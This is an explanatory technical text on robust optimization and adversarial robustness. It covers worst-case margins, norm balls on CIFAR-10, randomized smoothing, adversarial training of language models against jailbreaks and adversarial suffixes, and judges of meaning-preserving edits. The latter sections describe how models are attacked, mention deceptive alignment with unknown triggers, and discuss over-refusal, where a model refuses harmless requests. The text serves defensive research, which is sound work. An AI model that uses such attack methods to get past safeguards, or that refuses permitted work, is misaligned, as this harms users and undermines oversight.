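An adversary can push every error in the same direction. In the knapsack problem with $\Gamma = 36.8$, each item adds between 2 and 2.9 to the margin, so the margin is at most 107. A selection that uses the whole limit then has an estimated weight of at least 3,893. If the adversary makes every item 10% heavier, the load is at least 4,282, about 7% over the limit. This attack always succeeds, although the calculated probability of an overload was at most 0.57%.

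A probability calculated over the words of a prompt has the same problem. Someone who writes a jailbreak chooses all the words together, so treating them as independent errors makes no sense.

Only the deterministic guarantee remains, and it covers only attackers who can alter at most 36 items and add no more than 10% to each. An attacker who can alter just one item uses up the entire margin by making it 110 units heavier than its label. The evidence for $\Gamma$ therefore has to cover the size of the changes as well as their number.

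Robustness against an adversary can still require only a small loss. With a 5.5% loss, full protection works against any attacker who stays within the 10% limit, whatever they know and however they coordinate the changes. The loss is small because each error is small and the last units of capacity add relatively little value. If the weights could be wrong by 50%, full protection would take away a third of the capacity. Adding more items would not help, since the attacker could alter those too.

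### Decisions that can wait

The calculations so far assume that people make every decision before they learn anything about the true data. Often they can postpone some decisions. In adjustable robust optimization, a later decision $y$ becomes a function $y(u)$ of the errors $u$ that people have observed by then. Finding the best possible function is usually intractable. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, therefore describe a restriction to affine rules,

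$$y(u) = y_0 + Qu,$$

where the optimization chooses the vector $y_0$ and the matrix $Q$. A decision fixed in advance is the special case $Q = 0$, so allowing adjustment cannot make the guarantee worse.

How much it helps to delay decisions depends on what people can observe before making them. A small example by Gorissen and colleagues has two unknown numbers and three whole-number decisions. The best plan fixed in advance guarantees an objective value of 29. If two of the decisions can wait until the sign of the first unknown is known, the guarantee rises by 7%, to 31. Waiting for the sign of the second unknown adds nothing.

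Adjustment can also improve other cases while leaving the worst case unchanged. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simplified radiotherapy plan. Two parts of a tumour each need a total dose between 50 and 60, and both always receive the same dose. The doctors give a first dose, measure how much the tumour needs in total, and then give a second. Each of these two doses must be between 20 and 40, and healthy tissue absorbs a fixed share of the total.

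A plan fixed in advance has to give every patient 60. If the doctors start with 25 and adjust the second dose, a patient who needs 60 still receives 60, but one who needs 50 receives only 50. The first dose has to be small enough to allow this adjustment. After a first dose of 35, even the minimum second dose brings the total to 55, which is more than a patient who needs 50 should receive.

Against an adversary, waiting helps only if the first stage does no irreparable harm, the later observation is accurate, and the adversary cannot act again after the adjustment. Retraining an AI system after a mistake is an adjustment of this kind, so it suits only the low-stakes settings that Christiano describes.

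### Choosing among equally good worst cases

In the radiotherapy example, the fixed plan and both adjustable plans have the same worst case, so a method that compares only worst cases could recommend any of them. This weakness is general, and *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (Iancu and Trichakis, 2014) analyses it for linear problems. A worst-case optimal decision is Pareto efficient if no other worst-case optimal decision does at least as well in every scenario in the uncertainty set and strictly better in some scenario. Ordinary robust optimization can return a decision that is not Pareto efficient, and part of the price of robustness is then performance lost in some scenarios with no gain in any other.

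Iancu and Trichakis repair this by solving a second problem:

1. Solve the robust problem and note its worst-case value.
2. Choose a scenario in the interior of the uncertainty set, such as the one where all estimates are correct. Optimize performance in that scenario, with the requirement that the worst-case value must not get worse.

The second problem is about as hard to solve as the first. In tests on portfolios, inventories and project schedules, the resulting decisions performed considerably better than ordinary robust ones, without giving up any worst-case protection.

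The issue also arises for systems that make a sequence of decisions. A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts repeatedly, where each action affects both its reward and the next state. A policy sets the agent's action in each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers worst-case optimal policies, which maximize the lowest total reward over several possible models of the environment. No policy can do strictly better than a worst-case optimal one in every model, because it would then have a higher worst case. But another policy may do equally well in the worst model and better in all the rest. At least one worst-case optimal policy can't be improved on in this way, and one can find it by choosing a worst-case optimal policy with the highest sum of rewards over the models.

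This is the only one of the four methods that requires no new assumption about an attacker. It leaves the uncertainty set and the guaranteed value unchanged. However, if only one decision is worst-case optimal, there is no alternative to choose in the second step, so the price of robustness does not fall.

### Guarantees that weaken with distance

Another way to lower the price of robustness is to give the full guarantee over a smaller set and a weaker one beyond it. The globalized robust counterpart in Nemirovski's lectures does this. Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced it as the "comprehensive robust counterpart", and their example is a communication network. Building the network to keep delays short even during exceptional events would be too expensive, but losing the traffic from those events would also be bad. The operator can require normal delays for normal traffic and let delays grow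 in a controlled way as traffic exceeds the normal range.

For the feed mill, the requirement becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (a_j + d_j u_j)\, w_j \le b + \alpha\,\mathrm{dist}(u, U) \quad \text{for every } u.$$

Here $U$ is the normal range and $\alpha$ limits how fast the excess may grow with distance from $U$. Inside $U$ that distance is zero, so the original limit applies in full. A very large $\alpha$ gives practically no protection outside $U$, as in ordinary robust optimization.

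In this linear problem, it is easy to work out what the extra protection costs. Measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in the $u_j$, and write an error vector outside the set as $u = v + t$, where $v$ is the nearest point in $U$. The total error is then

$$\sum_j s_j v_j + \sum_j s_j t_j \;\le\; \text{margin} + \Big(\max_j s_j\Big) \sum_j |t_j|,$$

where $s_j$ is again the most that ingredient $j$ can add within its interval. The new requirement therefore holds if the recipe satisfies the old one and no $s_j$ is larger than $\alpha$. In other words, the mill must not depend too heavily on any single uncertain ingredient.

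With 100 ingredients that can each add 1 milligram and $\Gamma = 24.3$, the existing recipe satisfies the requirement for $\alpha = 1$, so the extra guarantee adds no cost. But it is weak, because an attacker who raises all 100 ingredients to their extremes, a distance of 75.7 from the set, can push the batch 75.7 milligrams over the limit. To halve the slope $\alpha$, the mill would have to use at most half as much of each uncertain ingredient, which may well be expensive.

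Unlike a linear constraint, a neural network can change its output abruptly just outside the uncertainty set, so a guarantee that failures worsen only gradually there would have to be established separately. Many failures that matter for alignment also have no natural degrees of severity. For example, recommending thalidomide during pregnancy is unacceptable however unusual the conversation was.

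### Setting the price first

In *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2021), the decision-maker first states how much performance to give up, and the optimization then looks for the most robust decision within that limit. The methods discussed so far work in the opposite order, where someone chooses the uncertainty set and then finds out how much performance is lost.

Let $f(w, z)$ be the cost of decision $w$ when the data are $z$, and let $\hat P$ be the distribution of past data. The decision-maker sets a target cost $\tau$, which is usually somewhat worse than the best cost achievable on the past data. The method then solves

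$$\min_{w,\; k \ge 0}\; k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{P}[f(w,z)] - \tau \le k\,\Delta(P, \hat P) \quad \text{for every distribution } P.$$

$\Delta$ measures the distance between two distributions, so the expected cost may exceed the target by at most $k$ for each unit of distance. Long and colleagues call $k$ a measure of fragility. The distance is zero on the past data, so the decision has to meet the target there. A robust decision meets the same target throughout a set, whereas the satisficing decision may miss it slightly inside the set. But the satisficing decision also limits the expected cost outside the set, where ordinary robust optimization sets no limit.

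Long and colleagues illustrate the difference with a stock-ordering problem. There are 20 shops, and each may need up to 40 units. A unit costs 1 if ordered in advance and 2 in an emergency. If robust optimization allows a total demand of up to 200, the worst case is five shops that need 40 units each. Ordering one unit in advance for every shop costs 20 and saves only 10 in emergency orders, so the best robust decision is to order nothing in advance.

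For satisficing, the reference case is zero demand and the target cost is 200. Ordering nothing gives a fragility of 1.75, while ordering ten units for every shop reduces it to 1.5, the lowest possible value. The table lists the total cost of each decision.

| Demand | Order nothing | Order ten units per shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| 40 units at five shops | 400 | 500 |
| 40 units at all 20 shops | 1,600 | 1,400 |

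Long and colleagues regard ordering nothing as inadequate protection, and they are right if the limit of 200 was a guess. If the limit is real, ordering nothing is cheaper both in the robust method's worst case and when there is no demand.

Satisficing mostly did better than robust optimization in their portfolio and inventory simulations, neither of which had an adversary. In the first, they used only 30 past observations to choose portfolios of ten stocks, and required that the average loss in the worst 5% of cases not exceed 10% of the capital. Portfolios optimized for the past data alone lost 25% in such cases when tested on new data. Satisficing mostly had a lower risk than robust optimization for the same average return, but the two performed about equally well with 300 observations and a loose limit on losses. In the inventory simulation, which had 20 shops, satisficing had lower costs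 both on average and in bad cases.

A target is also easier to choose than the size of a set. When Long and colleagues widened the range of possible demand in the second test, the set sizes that worked well changed greatly, while the good targets, expressed relative to the best cost on past data, hardly changed. In *From Optimization to Satisficing*, Ma, Long and Lu (2026) apply the same approach to a seller who is unsure how much buyers value a product. The seller sets a revenue target and minimizes the worst-case shortfall.

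The limit on losses does not require independent errors, so it also holds against an attacker who coordinates all the changes. But it is useful only if large distances are hard for the attacker to reach and harm grows slowly with distance. If one hidden sentence can turn safe medical advice into dangerous advice, $k$ has to be so large that the guarantee is very weak.

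## Norm balls around an input

Research on image classifiers also uses the box from the feed mill example, placing it around a single image. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, in this case the changes to the input. A norm ball allows every change up to a maximum size, called its radius.

### Three ways to measure a small change

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The values run from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The three common balls are defined below, where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$.

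| Ball | Requirement | A radius used on CIFAR-10 | Changes that just fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | 8/255 | All values move by 8 levels out of 255 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$ | 0.5 | One value moves by half its range, or all move by 2.3 levels |
| $\ell_1$ | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | 2000/255 | Seven values go from 0 to 1, or all move by 0.65 levels |

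In the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, an attacker can change each of the 3,072 colour values independently by up to 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

Changing each value $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with value $i$. The largest possible increase is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$ in the $\ell_\infty$ ball, $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$ in the $\ell_2$ ball and $\varepsilon \max_i |g_i|$ in the $\ell_1$ ball. The first two are the safety margins of the box and the ball from robust optimization, with $g_i$ in place of the ingredient errors. If every $g_i$ has the same size $g$, the three radii in the table allow increases of about $96g$, $28g$ and $8g$. The increase is largest in the $\ell_\infty$ ball because thousands of tiny changes add up.

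The norm and radius are therefore part of the claim, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both in its definition of an adversarial example. It adds that neither the $\ell_\infty$ nor the $\ell_2$ norm perfectly models human perception.

### Why researchers adopted the ball

Ideally, a classifier would give the right label to every picture that a person could label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, express this with an oracle, a function that returns the true label of any input. They define an adversarial example as any input on which the classifier and the oracle disagree. But nobody has such an oracle, and asking people about every altered picture is slow and expensive. Using a norm ball avoids this problem by assuming that every picture in the ball has the same correct label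 as the original, so the label in the dataset is enough to check them all. This assumption is why the label $y$ can stay fixed in the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues.

A ball is also easy to search. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the standard method, projected gradient descent, to train models on the 8/255 ball:

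1. Start from a random point in the ball.
2. Move each colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, set it back to the limit.
4. Repeat for ten steps in total, then train the model on the result.

The third step is simple because the limit applies to each value separately. The ten steps make a round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual.

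Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly throughout the ball. Testing with an attack gives only an upper bound on this share, because the attack may miss some failures. RobustBench, the standard public ranking of robust image classifiers, therefore tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. It also accepts results from attacks that researchers adapt to a particular model.

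Neither of these reasons has much to do with how attackers behave. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match and wants to get past a copyright filter. The viewers don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a large border, as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues argue that most papers on defences against small changes had not connected their rules to any specific security problem. This is a fair objection to calling a model secure because it withstands small changes. It matters less to someone who uses the ball as a simple test case, where a failure shows that the model is sensitive to things that should not matter.

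### A certificate from random noise

For some models, a proof can replace the search. Randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the exact $\ell_2$ radius in 2019, works with any classifier, however complicated, because it needs only the classifier's answers:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value.
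2. Run the classifier on each copy and take the most common answer, $A$, as the answer of the new, "smoothed" classifier.
3. With a fresh set of noisy copies, calculate a lower confidence limit $p$ for the probability that a copy gets the answer $A$. If $p$ is not above one half, give no certificate.
4. Otherwise, certify that the smoothed classifier answers $A$ everywhere within an $\ell_2$ distance of

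$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker changes the input by $\delta$. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of $\delta$. The move does the most damage if the region where the classifier answers $A$ lies entirely on the side that the cloud is leaving, with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then, the share of copies with the answer $A$ is still

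$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half whenever $\delta$ is shorter than $R$. Any other shape of region leaves a larger share.

If $\sigma = 0.25$ and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then with 99.9% confidence $p$ is at least 0.993 and the certified radius is about 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius is 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about half.

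The certificate is for the $\ell_2$ ball, and it does not transfer well to the more popular $\ell_\infty$ ball. A corner of the 8/255 ball is $\sqrt{3072}\cdot 8/255 \approx 1.74$ away from the original picture. Certifying that distance with $\sigma = 0.25$ would take about four trillion noisy copies, all classified the same way. With $\sigma = 1$, a $p$ of 96% would be enough, but the noise would have a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to white, and few pictures would stay recognisable. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.74 also contains changes that the $\ell_\infty$ ball excludes, such as turning one black pixel white.

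### Harmless changes outside the ball

Shifting a white handwritten digit on a black background by the width of its stroke changes some pixels from 1 to 0. The $\ell_\infty$ distance between the two images is then 1, the largest possible, although any reader would recognise the same digit. Small rotations have a similar effect.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested models on CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to three pixels. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 5.9% when the attacker could choose the worst combination of rotation and shift. A model adversarially trained on an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 4/255 had 71% accuracy against perturbations within that ball, but only about 9% against rotations and shifts. A model trained only on rotations and shifts had about 83% accuracy against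 them and 0% against perturbations within the ball.

One can add the missing changes to the set. A rotation with a shift has only three parameters, so Tramèr and Boneh could try all small combinations on a grid. Training on whichever attack was worse for each picture, noise or a rotation with a shift, gave 65.7% accuracy against an attacker who could use either. But when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with less noise, accuracy dropped to 56%. A list of separate sets can therefore leave out combinations of the changes it covers.

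### Small changes that alter the right answer

A ball can also contain inputs whose correct label differs from that of the original input. Tramèr and colleagues call an input an invariance-based adversarial example if someone has changed it enough to alter its correct label but the model still gives the old label. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A model that is robust in a ball containing both pictures has to label both as a 3.

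Their main test used a model with a mathematical proof that it labels at least 87% of test digits correctly under any $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. This radius is large, letting every pixel move by 40% of the range from black to white, but a classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white at 0.5 is unaffected by such changes to pure black and white pixels. People can still see the changes. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the limit, and for 88% of these at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label. The certified model agreed with the evaluators on only 12% of the 50 digits. On 100 digits edited by a program, it gave the original label 96% of the time and the label that people chose 63% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps its original label even when an edit has changed the correct one.

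Robustness made this problem worse. On the program's successful edits with radius 0.4, an undefended model agreed with people 51% of the time, while one of the models designed for $\ell_\infty$ robustness agreed with them 8% of the time.

Changing the radius does not generally solve the problem. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that alters a picture's correct label. If some harmless change is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, a radius below $\varepsilon^*$ excludes it, and a radius above $\varepsilon^*$ requires the model to keep the original label on a picture whose correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered photographs of a goldfinch, both at an $\ell_2$ distance of 19 from the original. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that people can't see.

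To avoid this, a better measure of distance would have to put all pictures with the same label closer together than any pictures with different labels. Anyone with such a measure could label a new picture by finding the nearest of ten known examples, one from each class. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that finding the measure is as hard as solving the original classification problem.

These digits are an extreme case because the radius is so large. At the ordinary CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, the problem is smaller but still noticeable. AutoAttack made the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassify 2,629 of 10,000 pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the altered pictures, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. Some were just unclear, but for 39% of the 727, most of the human raters chose the same wrong label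 as the network. If people labelled all the other pictures correctly, human accuracy on this benchmark would be about 90%. Three raters from one team are a small sample, but a perfect score is probably neither possible nor desirable.

Rando and colleagues describe robustness in the ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The 727 pictures suggest that it is necessary only when the radius is small enough to preserve the label.

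### When one norm works against another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. Their example has two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with high probability and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean of $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each weak feature gives almost no information about the class, but their sum can be quite informative.

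Suppose one attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is an $\ell_\infty$ ball, and another has an $\ell_1$ budget of 2. The first attacker starts from an input of class $+1$ and moves the mean of every weak feature from $\eta$ to $-\eta$. The second starts from class $-1$, where the weak features already have mean $-\eta$, and uses its whole budget to reverse the strong feature. Both attacks produce inputs with the same distribution, in which the strong feature points to $+1$ and the weak features point to $-1$, but the correct answers are opposite. Any answer that is right against one attacker is wrong against the other, so the classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, the same as if it ignored the input.

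The norms conflict less on real images. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against attacks in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 4/255 reached 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and a separate model trained for an $\ell_1$ ball of radius 2000/255 reached 66.2% under $\ell_1$ attacks. The $\ell_\infty$ model fell to 16.4% against an attacker who could use either ball. Training on the worse attack for each image raised this to 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% that would have been possible without any conflict. Most of the drop therefore came from training on only one norm.

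On handwritten digits, the conflict also made the search for adversarial examples unreliable. Models that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. The gradient is zero below that threshold, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced one such model's accuracy to about 50%.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

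Progress on the standard benchmark has been slow. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy on the 8/255 ball from about 71% to 73.7%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28%, and the paper lists none from after 2024. This model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, so an attacker can change its answer from right to wrong on about 18 of every 100 pictures.

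The larger ImageNet collection has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test models on it with a radius of 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four leading models in this setting, and the best scored 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 pictures.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and estimated that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips. The estimate assumes the training methods of the time, and the researchers expect better algorithms to lower it.

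Accuracy is lower still against several norms together. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) counts a picture as correct only if the model gets it right in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls. Its best method scores 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 73.58% on unaltered ImageNet-100 pictures. The ranking of models also depends on the radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the $\ell_\infty$ radius on ImageNet, and all ten models moved by at least two places.

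A high score also does not mean that a model classifies pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust classifiers confidently labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two labels matched each person's choice. One classifier could still have been clearly closer to people than the rest, but none was. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, matched participants' choices 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

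Norm balls around photographs leave out most possible inputs, which are not close to any photograph. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to a given class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. The images tended to vary in fewer directions for more robust networks, but even the best networks accepted far more images as members of a class than a person would. Leaving out such inputs may be tolerable for a relative failure condition, since noise has no correct label to preserve, but it is a serious gap if the failure is an output that must never occur.

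### Balls inside language models

A norm ball makes little sense for text itself, because nobody can change a word by 3%. But a language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by small amounts. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) used this in a method called continuous adversarial training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it again.

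Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a desired response $y$, such as a refusal, and a harmful response $\hat y$. Gradients are used to find a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings of the request that makes the harmful response more likely. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower

$$\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x + \delta) - \log f_\theta(y \mid x + \delta),$$

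where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a response. The model could do well on this by refusing everything, so the method also trains it on ordinary helpful conversations.

The protection carries over to real text. Zhang and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and two kinds of automated attack. Continuous adversarial training reduced the average attack success rate from 85.6% to 5%, though the stronger automated attack still succeeded 15% of the time. Each test used only 40 requests, so a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. The attacks were also standard ones, and Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a defence usually do much better.

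The result depends on the training method as well as the ball. A second method by Xhonneux and colleagues also perturbs embeddings but keeps the model close to its original behaviour instead of training it on helpful conversations. On another small model, Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate was 44% with this method and 10% with the first.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to a model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces. The procedure adds a small change to the activations at some layer, chosen to bring out the harmful behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. As Zhang and colleagues note, this doesn't require a prompt that causes the failure. That makes it attractive for deceptive alignment, where the trigger is unknown. Any trigger can affect the output only by changing the activations, so training might cover the resulting internal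 state without anyone finding the input. But this works only if that state lies in or near the ball around the original activations, and there is no general way to check that for an unknown trigger.

### Points that no text can produce

Zephyr-7B has 32,000 tokens, and each token's embedding consists of 4,096 numbers. These embeddings are isolated points, so nearly every other point in a ball around one of them corresponds to no token. If the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, the only text in the ball is the original request. Balls around activations have the same problem, since only some combinations of activations can result from a prompt.

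Why, then, does training on such points help against text? A partial explanation comes from the gradient. Let $h$ be the log-odds of the harmful response over the refusal, and let $g$ be the gradient of $h$ with respect to the embeddings. In a small $\ell_2$ ball of radius $r$, the worst case is about

$$h + r\lVert g\rVert_2,$$

so training reduces the gradient as well as $h$ itself. Replacing a word moves the embeddings by some larger amount $v$, which changes the log-odds by roughly $g\cdot v$. This can't exceed $\lVert g\rVert_2\lVert v\rVert_2$, so a smaller gradient also weakens changes that lie well outside the ball. The argument assumes that the model is roughly linear over the distance between two words, which may not be true. It also does not cover attacks that add words.

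Some attacks append a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues found in 2025, both in theory and in experiments, that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. If this scaling holds, doubling the length used in training roughly quadruples the length the model can resist. As in robust optimization, the set used to make a decision can be smaller than the set the decision protects against, which is useful because searching for long suffixes during training takes a lot of compute. However, the result is about suffixes and gives no reason to expect protection against a request hidden in a role-play story.

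Training on attacks in real text as well as on norm balls can make a model more robust. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, MixAT, which trains on both text attacks and changes to embeddings, had an average attack success rate of 1.25% on Zephyr-7B and 3.1% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 7.5% and 6.25% in their own runs of continuous adversarial training. Rando and colleagues point out that nobody can formally quantify the security of a model trained in this way. Even a proof for the whole ball would mostly cover embeddings that never occur.

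The excess coverage may cause over-refusal. If the ball around a harmful request is large enough to contain the embeddings of a harmless one, the model has to refuse both. This is the same mistake as labelling the altered 5 as a 3. Training on helpful conversations counteracts over-refusal, but only where there are examples.

In the tests, Zephyr-7B became only modestly less useful. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59% to 56%, and it answered 97.5% of 40 simple harmless questions, down from 100%. Llama-3-8B did much worse on the harmless questions when trained with a variant that gives more weight to the hardest training examples. It scored only 65% on them, though none of the attacks on it succeeded.

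## Edits that preserve meaning

A norm ball leaves out harmless changes, such as a small rotation, and can include changes that alter the right answer. Defining the set by content would avoid both faults. For a given input $x$, it would contain every input with the same content, however large the numerical difference:

$$S(x) = \{x' : x' \text{ has the same content as } x\}.$$

A semantic edit might crop a photograph, change its lighting, or reword a text, but no formula determines whether two inputs have the same content.

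### The judge of sameness

A person or an automated system therefore has to judge which inputs belong to $S(x)$, and any judge makes mistakes, so the set used in practice may differ from the intended one. If the judge accepts an edit that changed the meaning, a model that correctly changes its answer counts as having failed. If the judge rejects a true paraphrase, a failure on that paraphrase goes unnoticed.

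Small error rates add up when a test looks for the worst case. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write paraphrases and judge them. On a standard test of sentence similarity, over 90% of the pairs it rated as highly similar really were. If each accepted paraphrase independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a group of ten contains at least one wrong paraphrase 65% of the time.

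A cheaper way to check whether an edit preserves meaning is to compute a similarity score. A program turns each text into an embedding (here, one list of numbers for the whole text), and the score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) accepted a rewording if its similarity to the original was at least 0.60. That allows an angle of up to 53 degrees. Such a threshold does not sort texts into groups with the same meaning, because two accepted rewordings of the same request can be 106 degrees apart, with a similarity of −0.28.

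Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, measured how well embeddings separate paraphrases from edits that change the meaning. For each of 209 short questions, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits, such as adding a negation or swapping a name. Three other models checked the results. A threshold can separate the two groups only if every paraphrase is closer to the original than every meaning-changing edit. This was true for only 20–30% of the short questions, compared with 98–100% of long paragraphs. One unusual paraphrase is enough to break this criterion, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover unusual paraphrases too.

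Koomullil uses computer-checked proofs for the steps around a language model, and lists the judge's correctness among the assumptions that neither mathematics nor cryptography can remove. Anyone who relies on such a proof should ask for evidence that the judge is correct, and for new evidence when the judge or the kind of text changes.

Whether an edit preserves meaning also depends on which differences the observer notices. If two programs return the same results but one takes an hour longer, they are equivalent to an observer who checks only the results, but not to one who also measures running time. *GenOS* (2026), which proposes certificates for AI code generation, therefore requires each certificate to state which observer decides whether two results are equivalent. A guarantee for an observer who notices more differences also holds for one who notices fewer, but not the other way round.

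### What attackers are free to change

Whether $S(x)$ is the right set for security depends on what the attacker can submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces:

| Action space | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | No convincing one found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
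| Non-suspicious input | Any input that seems genuine to a person | An advertisement with hidden commands for a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a certain content | Spam that has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The set $S(x)$ corresponds to the content-preserving case. Viewers of the pirated boxing stream accept obvious changes, and some real pirates film the match off a television screen. Such edits put the video far outside any useful norm ball, but it still shows the same match.

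In the last three cases, the attacker does not have to start from a given input. A spammer can design an image from scratch, and a filter that catches every edit of known spam may still miss it.

Gilmer and colleagues found no real system where an attack had to be undetectable, though they grant that inconspicuous changes can help an attacker, for instance by delaying detection. Researchers often motivate defences with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over is easier and works every time.

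### Toy problems as a first test

Gilmer and colleagues therefore describe most problems in work on small-perturbation defences as "abstract, toy games". They also tried a content-preserving attack on the leading defence for handwritten digits, by Mądry and colleagues. The attack changed only background pixels, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Even drawing a line across the picture at a random angle fooled the model after a median of six tries.

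Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of this critique, helped introduce the norm-ball problem in 2014 as a deliberate toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions were simply to train models on inputs from the ball, and they did not seem to carry over.

Rando and colleagues still see value in such problems. They argue that a field that cannot make progress on a carefully limited problem has little hope with vaguer ones. As possible equivalents for language models, they mention jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length or make a limited number of changes to a sentence.

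A ball small enough to preserve content lies inside $S(x)$, so it is a good first test. But passing that test is a poor final goal, because a model trained on the ball can pass and still fail on the simplest edits outside it.

### Which edits should change the answer

The definition of $S(x)$ is easiest to apply to a paraphrase, which should normally leave the content of the answer unchanged, but people can disagree about what counts as a paraphrase. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of why models refuse harmless tasks, uses nine versions of a classification prompt. Some let the model explain its answer, and others force it to pick one of two labels. A model that expresses doubt in the first case and picks a label in the second is being consistent.

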